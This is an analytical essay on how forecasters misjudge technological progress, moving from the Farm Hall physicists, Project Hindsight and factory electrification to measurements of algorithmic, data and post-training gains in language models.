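In the summer of 1945 the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house in England, and secretly recorded their conversations. On 6 August the scientists learned that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German uranium project, said "I don't believe a word of the whole thing", according to GHDI's *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*. Otto Hahn, who helped discover nuclear fission in 1938, had thought a bomb was twenty years away.

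Heisenberg told the others that discoveries can always bring surprises, but that an invention should surprise only people who have never worked on it. He found it odd that he was surprised after working on the subject for five years.

Part of the error was in the physics. A bomb needs a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. The usual material is uranium-235, which fissions easily but makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. That night Heisenberg explained to Hahn how much a bomb would need. If each fission releases two neutrons and both cause further fissions, about 80 doublings will split the 10²⁴ or so atoms in a kilogram, because 2⁸⁰ is about 10²⁴. A neutron travels about 6 cm between collisions and changes direction at random, so after 80 steps it will typically be 6 × √80, or about 54 cm, from where it started. Heisenberg took this distance as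 the radius of the bomb.

Bernstein and Cassidy, in *Bomb Apologetics* (1995), explain why this is wrong. The chain reaction grows as long as each fission causes, on average, more than one other, even if some neutrons escape from the uranium. A far smaller sphere meets that condition. Heisenberg also made a smaller, arithmetical mistake, because a sphere of the radius he gave would weigh 13 tons, not "about a ton". By mid-August 1945 the Americans had made about 70 kg of enriched uranium in total, enough for one bomb.

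Heisenberg corrected himself within eight days. In a lecture to the other prisoners on 14 August, he gave a critical radius of 6.2 cm, which corresponds to roughly 19 kg. Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, argue that he could have worked this out years earlier. In a report for the German army in 1939–40, he had calculated how many neutrons escape from a uranium sphere for each one that an outside source puts in:

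escaping neutrons per source neutron = 1 / cos(R/l)

R is the sphere's radius, and l measures how far neutrons spread through the uranium. As R approaches (π/2) × l, the ratio becomes infinite, so the reaction no longer needs a source. His reactor theory thus already contained the equation for a critical radius, but he had not applied it to a bomb.

Historians and physicists disagree about how much Heisenberg understood. Meyer and Schwarz think he used the random walk only to give Hahn, a chemist, a simple picture. Bernstein and Cassidy consider it absurd that he hid a deeper understanding from Hahn. Other evidence is mixed. An anonymous report to the German army in spring 1942 estimated a critical mass of 10 to 100 kg, and *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) mentions the assumption that this figure came from Heisenberg. Hahn also remembered him saying 50 kg. A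 talk from February 1942, included in *A Lecture on Bomb Physics* (Heisenberg and Cassidy, 1995), shows that he knew the basic ways of obtaining material for a bomb. He had probably heard or made a reasonable estimate of the critical mass at some point without ever working through the theory carefully.

The other part of the error was industrial. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts the German nuclear budget at about 10 million marks for the whole war. The American project cost about $2 billion, some 500 times as much at the 1940 exchange rate, and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. One of its plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium isotopes with mass spectrographs, laboratory instruments that had been enlarged to industrial size. Oak Ridge eventually used almost 1% of all the electricity generated in the United States.

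The Germans grasped this quickly once they believed the news. Paul Harteck suggested that evening that the Americans might have used 100,000 mass spectrographs, each making a milligram a day. He was right about the kind of machine. He added that Germany could never have spared the workers. Heisenberg said that in 1942 nobody would have had the moral courage to ask the government for 120,000 men.

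The physics and industrial errors were connected. Heisenberg told Hahn that he had never worked out the critical mass because he "never believed one could get pure '235'". His pessimism about the factory gave him little reason to do the calculation, and without a reliable calculation nobody could judge whether the factory was worth building. In Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls started with the calculation, spending a few days on it in March 1940. Their estimate of the critical mass was much too small. It persuaded officials to take the idea seriously.

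Popp and colleagues conclude that Heisenberg was right that a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means during the war, but that at Farm Hall he wrongly applied that judgement to the United States. Misjudging industrial effort was therefore the larger part of the error about Hiroshima, although the scientists' own testimony on this point needs some discount. Within a day, some of them claimed they had failed because they had not wanted to succeed, so they had a motive to talk about manpower and principle instead of gaps in their physics. Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb*, a review of a history of the German project, adds that building a bomb takes far more than calculating a critical mass.

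The American atomic bomb is a mixture by the definitions used here. The discovery of fission in 1938 was a breakthrough, and most of the uranium work after that was engineering on an enormous scale. The plutonium route required more new science. Plutonium was a newly made element, and the Americans had to learn its chemistry and metallurgy and then find a way to compress it fast enough to explode.

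### Two attempts to measure the shares

In the 1960s two American agencies tried to replace such stories with counts. The Department of Defense began Project Hindsight to find out what its research money had bought. The *Project Hindsight Final Report* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how teams of specialists compared 20 recent military systems, including missiles, torpedoes, a radar and a transport aircraft, with the equipment they replaced. The teams looked for improvements that depended on new knowledge and traced each one back to "events", meaning new ideas together with the work that first tested them. They had about three months for each system and described 710 events in total.

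Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson summarised the results in *Project Hindsight*, published in *Science* in 1967. They classified 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3%, about two of the 710 events, came from undirected science, meaning research with no practical purpose. Sherwin and Isenson attributed the new systems' better performance mainly to the combined effect of many innovations, most of them minor on their own.

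The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned its own study, TRACES (*Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*, 1968). It traced the history of five innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and a chemical technique called matrix isolation. The study classified about 70% of the key events as basic research with no particular application in mind, 20% as research towards a practical goal and 10% as development.

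Much of the difference comes from how far back each study looked. Hindsight counted only contributions made after the Second World War, so its window was about 20 years. TRACES went back 50 years or more and found that basic research was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Suppose a device draws on 70 pieces of basic research and 30 pieces of applied work. All the applied work is less than 20 years old, but only five pieces of the basic research are. Basic research will make up 70% of the contributions in a study of the device's full history, but only 5 of 35, or 14%, in a study with a 20-year window.

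The Hindsight and TRACES researchers also asked different questions. The Hindsight teams explained why one system improved on another, so they left out anything the two systems shared, such as Newton's laws or the theory of radio. The TRACES researchers explained where a technology had come from. The two groups also chose different technologies, and each agency got figures that favoured the kind of work it funded. Both methods count a major theory and a small improvement to a component as one event each, so neither percentage measures importance.

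Sherwin and Isenson did not think their result counted against undirected science over 50 years or more, which makes the two studies easier to reconcile. For a forecaster, the length of the forecast matters most. Most of the basic science behind a product that will appear in five years probably exists already, so the remaining uncertainty is largely about engineering. A forecast for 40 years ahead has to allow for new discoveries.

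Only about 10% of the innovations existed when designers drew up the older systems. The rest were new inventions, mostly small ones, which engineers usually made for a particular system or problem. The 91% is therefore not the share of progress that comes from assembling known parts. For example, the Wrights' wind-tunnel data would probably have counted as technology on this scheme, even though it did not yet exist in 1900.

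The final report on Hindsight also contains good evidence of forecasts that were too optimistic about timing. The military began developing at least three systems, the Bullpup and Lance missiles and the C-141 transport aircraft, after being assured that the necessary knowledge was in hand, but the dates of the events showed that it was not. About 41% of the events behind Lance, and about 60% of those behind the Minuteman II missile, came after development had begun. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering explained that designers extrapolated from experience, and the more advanced the proposed system, the further they had to extrapolate.

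### Why specialists miss new arrangements

Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark offered an explanation for the opposite error in *Architectural Innovation* (1990), a study of why established companies fail when products change only slightly. They distinguished knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how they fit together, and used this distinction to define four kinds of innovation.

| | Components fit together as before | Components fit together differently |
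|---|---|---|
| Same core ideas | Incremental | Architectural |
| New core ideas | Modular | Radical |

Their simplest example is a large ceiling fan. Better blades would be an incremental innovation, and central air conditioning would be a radical one. A small portable fan would be an architectural innovation, since it also has blades and a motor, but their sizes and the way they affect each other are different.

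Henderson and Clark tested the idea on photolithographic aligners, the machines that project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Between the early 1960s and the mid-1980s the industry went through several generations of aligner, and the leader in each failed to lead the next. Kasper Instruments, one of these leaders, had done well with contact aligners, in which the patterned mask touches the wafer. The next generation left a tiny gap between mask and wafer, so accuracy depended on how the gap-setting mechanism worked with the rest of the machine. Kasper's engineers examined a rival machine from Canon and dismissed it as a copy of their own, recognising the parts but missing the changes in how they worked together.

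The paper's explanation is organisational. Once a design settles, a company divides its engineers into teams by component. The teams learn which information to pass on and which to ignore, and after some years nobody thinks about how the components fit together because that no longer changes. This works well until a competitor arranges the components differently.

Experts who specialise in one component may have the same blind spot when they forecast technology, as Newcomb's attention to metals and engines suggests. But Henderson and Clark were explaining why companies in one industry made poor products, rather than why people made poor predictions. New entrants did see the possibilities, so the blind spot was limited to particular organisations and not shared by everyone who knew the technology.

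### Forty years from the dynamo to the electric factory

A working system can still take decades to change an economy. The economic historian Paul David described the best-known case in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. In 1899, electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not reach half until about 1920. The large productivity gains came in the 1920s.

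David traced much of the delay to the layout of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners put the machines that needed the most power near the shafts and often built factories with several floors. The first factories to go electric usually kept this system and replaced the steam engine with a large motor, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

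The larger benefit came when each machine had its own motor. Factories no longer needed the shafts, so builders could put up lighter, single-story buildings and managers could arrange machines in the order of the work. One section could also stop without stopping the rest. But this required new buildings, and architects and engineers who knew how to design them. Owners with sound steam-powered factories had little reason to scrap them, and electricity was expensive at first. David estimated that the spread of these motors accounted for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s.

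This is a deployment delay by the definitions used here, because motors and generators worked long before factories made good use of them. A forecaster who knew in 1890 that electric power worked could easily have predicted the productivity boom twenty or thirty years too early. But the length of this delay does not apply to other technologies. Software can reach users through computers they already own, whereas electric factories spread only as old buildings wore out. David himself warned against taking the comparison with computers too far.

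### Famous successes are a selected sample

Stories about experts who said "impossible" survive because the experts were wrong. Suppose experts declare 100 goals out of reach without new science, and engineers reach 10 of them with known parts. If writers retell only those 10 cases, readers will think the experts were always wrong, although they were right about the other 90. The Wrights' flight is famous partly because experts were wrong about it, as is the unexpectedly early victory of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that combined known methods of search and learning.

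A less famous example supports Newcomb. Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by setting off explosives in the sky. Scientists correctly called the attempt absurd, though some people ridiculed them for it.

Fusion power is a larger case in which confidence in known science led people to expect a technology too soon. Physicists understood the basic reactions by the 1930s, and the hydrogen bomb released fusion energy in 1952. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how hot and dense the fuel would have to be, and for how long, for a reactor to produce more energy than it consumed. The same year, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that researchers would find a way to control fusion within two decades.

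More than seventy years later, no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California obtained 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. The partners in ITER, the largest international reactor project, originally planned to start it up in 2016, but in 2024 they postponed the start of research to 2034.

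Engineering is only part of the reason. Some of the missing parts were scientific, because hot fuel was unstable and leaked heat in ways that the physicists of the 1950s had not foreseen and could not have known from the reaction itself. People found these gaps when they tried to build machines, much as they did with the Hindsight missiles.

The transistor is a case where Newcomb's rule would have worked. Telephone companies wanted a smaller and more reliable replacement for the vacuum tube. Julius Lilienfeld patented a solid-state amplifier in the 1920s, but there is no good evidence that he ever had a useful one. In 1945 William Shockley of Bell Labs tried a similar design, and it failed. The next year his colleague John Bardeen explained that electrons trapped at the surface of the material had shielded its interior from the controlling voltage. Bardeen and Walter Brattain investigated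 these surface effects and built the first working transistor in December 1947.

They relied on the quantum theory of electrons in solids, which physicists had developed only around 1930, and their experiments revealed a new way for current to flow near the surface. Neither could have come from rearranging vacuum-tube parts. Even the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, whose study had credited science with so little, thought it very unlikely that people ignorant of quantum theory could have invented the transistor. Engineering mattered too, because wartime radar work had produced much purer germanium than Lilienfeld could have bought.

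These cases show that forecasters can make either mistake, but not how often they make each one. Hindsight and TRACES don't show that either, because both started with technologies that worked. A fair estimate would need a list of goals and dated forecasts compiled before the outcomes were known, with the failures left in.

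## How much progress in pretraining comes from new algorithms?

Project Hindsight counted ideas without weighing their importance. Language model researchers have a better unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which measures an improvement by how much training compute it saves, whether it came from a famous paper or a month spent cleaning up web pages.

These gains multiply, so researchers usually compare them on a logarithmic scale. If one change cuts the compute by a factor of 100 and another by a factor of 10, together they cut it by a factor of 1,000. The larger change accounts for two-thirds of the logarithmic gain, because 100 is 10² and 1,000 is 10³.

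### The eight-month halving time

Many forecasts rely on an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. The team gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and recorded each model's size, the amount of its training text and its loss on a standard collection of text. They then fitted an equation of this form:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. To represent progress, the team replaced N and D with effective values that grow exponentially with the year of publication, which treats a newer model as if it had more weights and training text than it really had. The team estimated the speed of progress from the growth rates that best fitted the 231 results. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so doubling both effective values counts as a fourfold gain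 in compute.

On this measure, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that better methods had the same effect as about a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, accounting for slightly under two-thirds of the logarithmic growth in effective compute. When the team instead calculated how much each factor had lowered the models' predicted error, compute scaling accounted for 60–95% of the reduction and algorithms for 5–40%.

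Ho and colleagues warned that none of their models directly showed a gain of 22,000. Developers also adopted better methods and larger training runs at the same time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate statistically. Anson Ho later noted in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the equation also treats every developer as having equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could lower the estimated yearly growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

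### Two changes whose value grows with compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the factor of 22,000 by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components cut compute by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested changes cut it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying their separate gains. The total stayed below 100 even after the team added generous published estimates for improvements they could not test, such as better data.

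The team attributed most of the missing gain to two changes that save more compute as training runs grow. One was the switch from LSTM networks to transformers. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and must compress everything it has read into a fixed-size memory. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, lets each token draw directly on any earlier token. In tests by Gundlach and colleagues, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

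The other change corrected a rule about model size. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times as much compute to make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 the DeepMind team that trained Chinchilla found that size and text should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. Kaplan's team had studied small models and had not counted all of the models' weights. The two rules give similar results at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, so the mistake mattered only as models grew.

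Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated both changes to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model of 2023.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to an early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes in the total | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two large changes therefore make up 88% of the logarithmic gain. Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with only a 7.2-fold gain, or about 20% of their total. In their equation, the transformer lowered the loss by a fixed proportion, so its advantage could grow only a little with scale.

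The growth comes from a difference in exponents. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls as a × C^(−α) under an old method and as b × C^(−β) under a new one, where C is training compute. Setting the two losses equal shows how many times more compute the old method would need:

gain = K × C^(β/α − 1)

K is a constant. If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale, but if β is larger than α, it rises with compute. With made-up values of 0.10 for α and 0.13 for β, the gain doubles each time compute grows tenfold.

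| Compute used with the new method | Compute the old method would need | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 |
| 10²⁰ | 8 × 10²⁰ | 8 |
| 10²² | 32 × 10²² | 32 |

Suppose researchers invent this method when training runs use 10¹⁸ operations, and afterwards developers change only the size of the runs. If compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, it reaches 10²² operations in about six and a half years. Over that period, efficiency measured against the old method would improve by about 53% a year, while efficiency measured against the new method would not improve at all.

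Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern with real designs. They studied a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only some of their weights for each token. The efficiency of this series rises by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at about twice that of an ordinary transformer.

If growth in compute slows, a forecaster who projects compute and algorithms as independent trends will predict progress too early, because part of the supposed algorithmic trend will slow too. Forecasters are likely to make the opposite error when a method is new, because a design whose benefit grows with scale may look unimpressive in small experiments until someone pays for a large run.

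This problem may affect companies' internal figures less. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that a company compares its new methods with those it used a year earlier. In that case, only one year of compute growth inflates the result.

The evidence that transformers scale better than LSTMs is stronger than the evidence for the figure of 352. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the team extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. An earlier version of their analysis put the total gain at more than 20,000, according to Epoch AI, and a commenter on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* quoted a share of 91% for the two changes. The revision cut the total to 3,360 but barely changed the share. The two changes also still account for most of the gain when the team varies the difference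 in exponents by 25% either way. However, few people have tuned LSTMs at large scale, and better tuning might narrow the gap with transformers.

### Better models or better data?

The equation that produced the eight-month figure does not separate the effect of better text from the effect of using the same text better. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that a large fraction of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. Millidge's short list of important new methods starts with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and "mid-training" (an extra stage between pretraining and post-training), both of which depend heavily on their datasets.

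In September 2026 two researchers investigated this question by training models with different combinations of old and new recipes and data, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per model. They chose one published recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The oldest dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest came from scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a classifier trained to pick out useful pages. The researchers compared the models on ten benchmarks because loss on any one dataset would have favoured models trained on similar text.

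At the largest budget, six years of better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and six years of better model recipes gave 3.7. The share of data in the logarithmic gain is:

log 12.0 / (log 12.0 + log 3.7) = 66%

That percentage is only a rough guide. Multiplying the two gains gives a 44-fold improvement, but the researchers' estimate of the combined gain, 1.57-fold a year, compounds to only about 15-fold over six years. Either the gains overlap or the separate estimates are too high.

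The experiment was also tiny by commercial standards. GPT-4 used about two million times more compute than the experiment's largest runs. Careful text selection may help large models less than small ones, because small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, while large models need so much text that strict filtering would force them to train on the same pages many times. Many changes to model design keep very large runs stable or fit them into memory, and these save no compute in a small run.

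The benchmarks were fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests of English. Models trained on a dataset that added patents, court opinions and computer code did much worse than those trained on the older Reddit-based one, probably because the tests didn't cover that material. On the other hand, the experiment left out text written by paid experts or by other models, so it may have missed some of the most valuable data that companies use.

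Some of the gain attributed to better data may come from repeating it less. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, an analysis by a member of Gundlach's team, compares GPT-2 with a replication by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The original processed about 100 billion tokens. Karpathy matched its accuracy on a common-sense benchmark with fewer than 30 billion, using filtered educational web pages. But OpenAI probably trained on a small dataset about ten times over, whereas replications usually use each page once. With the amount of text held equal, the analysis estimates that better quality accounts for a gain of only 2 to 4 times. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a comparison in which most historical web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another.

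Data written by models makes training compute harder to account for. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. The implied efficiency gain of more than 30 times leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability, but this does not show that a developer could have reached that ability for the first time with 3% of the compute.

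### How much do the small refinements add?

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the basic learning method has improved surprisingly little since the transformer. Excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he estimates a gain of less than tenfold between 2018 and early 2026, or about 30% a year. He allows a factor of about 3 for mixture of experts, less than 1.5 for five other well-known refinements combined, and 2 for everything else.

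Byrnes excludes better data from this figure. He also excludes work that lets models handle long documents, which he considers important but cannot quantify. He separates out optimisation for particular chips as well, because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity. Each new generation of hardware creates more of this work, but the gains do not compound indefinitely.

To check his account, Byrnes used nanochat, Karpathy's program for training a model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. The training costs about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from optimisation and 8 from data. Excluding hardware, data would account for 45% of the remaining gain on a log scale, learning methods for 35% and optimisation for 20%.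 Byrnes did not measure the four factors but chose them to show that his account could fit the total.

Dario Amodei's estimate is much higher. In 2025 he guessed that algorithmic progress was worth about 4x a year, and said that leading companies regularly find improvements of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and occasionally 10x. Byrnes suspects some double counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, but only 40% after it expands the cluster. If its engineers restore 60%, the company may record an algorithmic gain of 1.5x. But a forecaster who also counts all the new chips as extra compute has already assumed that they work as well as the old ones, and so counts the same gain twice. However, Amodei knows what happens inside a leading company, and Byrnes writes that he has no experience of training language models.

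The main objection to Byrnes's low figure comes from the published recipes for open models. A commenter pointed out that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, contained refinements to mixture of experts that Gundlach and colleagues had not considered. Byrnes first estimated the gain beyond the transformer and Chinchilla at a factor of 3 to 5, then raised it to 10 after comments like this one. Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, far more than anyone has tested together.

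The total gain from a long list of refinements depends heavily on how much each one contributes. If 36 refinements combined perfectly, the total would be a factor of about 6 if each saved 5%, and about 700 if each gave a factor of 1.2. The experiments suggest a total nearer the lower end. When Gundlach and colleagues combined refinements, the gains fell well short of their product, and six years of open recipes gave a factor of only 3.7. But both tests were small, and neither could include methods that companies keep secret.

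The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, shows refinement as it happens. Contestants train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss on eight chips, as fast as they can. The data and the model's size stay nearly constant, and every record comes with its code. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that efficiency under these conditions has improved by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2019. In a version of the contest for a larger model, most new records were only modestly faster than the last. The speedrun's founder warned that some of the tricks probably would not work on larger models, so even the 1.6 estimate may partly reflect tuning for one contest.

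### Why the yearly estimates disagree

The published rates differ largely because they cover different things.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | 1.6 | Training method, with data and model size held nearly fixed |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Model design and the Chinchilla correction, extrapolated to large runs |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3 | Anything that lowers loss on standard text, including better data |
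| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | About 6 | Anything that raises benchmark scores, including data and some later training |

Over three years, the lowest rate compounds to a factor of 4 and the highest to a factor of 216. The sixfold rate includes some progress from better data and later training, so it doesn't mean that algorithms become six times better every year. A forecaster who adds a separate allowance for either will count some of the same progress twice.

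The sixfold rate comes from the work behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It is very uncertain, with confidence intervals from 2 to 50 across different families of models. Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates even faster progress, measured by how quickly later models match an earlier one with less compute. A commenter objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less.

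Jared Kaplan, whose 2020 rule Chinchilla corrected, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is less than five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan concludes that training compute is no longer a sufficient guide to what a model can do.

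Kaplan's statement and the finding that compute contributed more than algorithms can both be true. Ho and colleagues studied pretraining loss up to 2023, while Kaplan is describing the capabilities of finished models in a later period, when companies were also investing heavily in reinforcement learning. If his figures are right and training compute has grown so little, old ideas becoming more valuable at larger scale cannot explain much of the recent progress. Epoch AI made a similar point in early 2026 and considered better data the more likely cause.

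### Which of these gains are integration?

"Algorithmic progress" in pretraining consists of a few large ideas, many small refinements and a lot of work on data. The transformer is the closest to a breakthrough. Most of its parts had already been published, including attention, which lets one token draw on another. Researchers had added attention to translation networks in 2014. The new idea was to build the whole network around it and drop the step-by-step reading that LSTMs used. By the publication test, the transformer is largely integration. The principle test is less clear, because an expert in 2017 might have predicted a good translation system but would probably not have predicted an advantage over LSTMs that kept growing across many orders of magnitude of compute.

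For the Chinchilla correction, DeepMind's researchers measured how model size and the amount of training text should grow together, and replaced an accepted rule. They introduced no new kind of model. The correction resembles the Wright brothers' discovery that the standard constant in the lift formula was wrong. Both count as integration by the principle test, though both took original research and produced new knowledge.

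The refinements are harder to label individually, because each was a new method when it first appeared. Mixture of experts dates from 1991, so its use in language models is integration. A new way of encoding token position is a small invention, but combining it with twenty other published changes in the next year's model is integration. The gap between 7.9 and 21.7 in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that integration takes work because an improvement that helps alone may add much less once others are in place.

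Most data work is integration by all three tests. Removing duplicates, training a classifier to select pages and choosing a mixture of sources are known techniques, and an informed expert would expect them to help. Distillation was also a standard method by the late 2010s. The exact benefit of these methods was harder to foresee, and so was how much companies would spend on them.

Integration's share of the progress therefore depends heavily on the starting date. If we start from the LSTMs of the early 2010s, the transformer, an idea close to a breakthrough, supplies 72% of the logarithmic gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. The transformer was already known by 2019, and nearly all the documented gains in pretraining efficiency since then come from data, refinements and the Chinchilla correction. A forecaster in 2019 who expected efficiency to stall until someone had another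 idea as important as the transformer would have predicted too little progress.

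## How much does later training add to the same base model?

Studies of pretraining efficiency show how good a base model developers can get from a given amount of compute, but not how much later training can improve it. Outsiders could only guess at that improvement while companies kept their pretraining losses secret. OpenAI published its losses in November 2026, and Anthropic published its own in December.

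### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured

Pachocki released the losses of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onwards, partly as a basis for limits on development. OpenAI measured them on code it had kept out of the training data, so no model could have memorised it. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 by the time OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. This means GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a probability of about 37% on (geometric) average, and the later model about 47%.

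Kaplan replied twelve days later with Anthropic's curve. It runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic also used its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels.

Both curves describe base models. The loss listed for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, is the loss before any reinforcement learning. If two products have the same loss but very different abilities, most of the difference probably arose after pretraining.

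### 2023 to 2025: flat loss, rising capability

Loss barely changed between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model.

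Kaplan compared the losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists these figures for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. For comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 24 points apart on Epoch AI's own index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, with smaller differences in their scores of 130, 133 and 140.

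GPT-4.5 provides a rough estimate of how much pretraining would have had to lower the loss to match o3. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. At that rate, a 22-point gain would require a loss about 0.06 lower. Cotra and Denain find that OpenAI's loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, so that reduction would have taken nearly three years. One pair of models is weak evidence for this rate, and some of GPT-4.5's 10-point gain may have come from better post-training.

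Training produced only part of the 22 points. Epoch AI notes that, within a few months of each other, developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and companies spent more compute on each answer. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it replies, so part of its higher score comes from the extra computation it does when answering.

### How reinforcement learning produces the gain

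Suppose a developer has a large set of mathematics problems with known answers. The model attempts one of them 16 times, writing out its steps, and a program checks each final answer. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely. In a simple version of the method:

change in weights ∝ (r − r̄) × ∇ log p(attempt)

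Here r is the reward for an attempt, r̄ is the average reward for all 16, and the last term is the direction to move the weights to make that attempt more probable. If four attempts succeed, r̄ is 0.25, so r − r̄ is +0.75 for each correct attempt, which makes it more probable, and −0.25 for each wrong one, which makes it less probable. The software repeats this over many thousands of problems.

The model can learn to reason without being told how, because attempts in which it happens to check a result or drop an approach that isn't working succeed more often, so those habits become more common. They matter a great deal in long solutions. A model that makes a mistake in 1% of steps will complete a 100-step solution without a mistake only 37% of the time. If it learns to notice and repair nine out of ten of its mistakes, it will finish with none left unrepaired 90% of the time, even though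 it makes as many as before.

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an unusually clean demonstration of the effect of later training in January 2025, when it applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with no human examples of reasoning. Accuracy on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, and the answers became much longer as training went on.

The method depends on the base model because it can only reinforce solutions the model already finds some of the time. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average and the weights do not change. A model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, compared with 56% for a model that solves it 5% of the time. A modest improvement in the base model can therefore make a problem useful for training when it previously had almost no effect.

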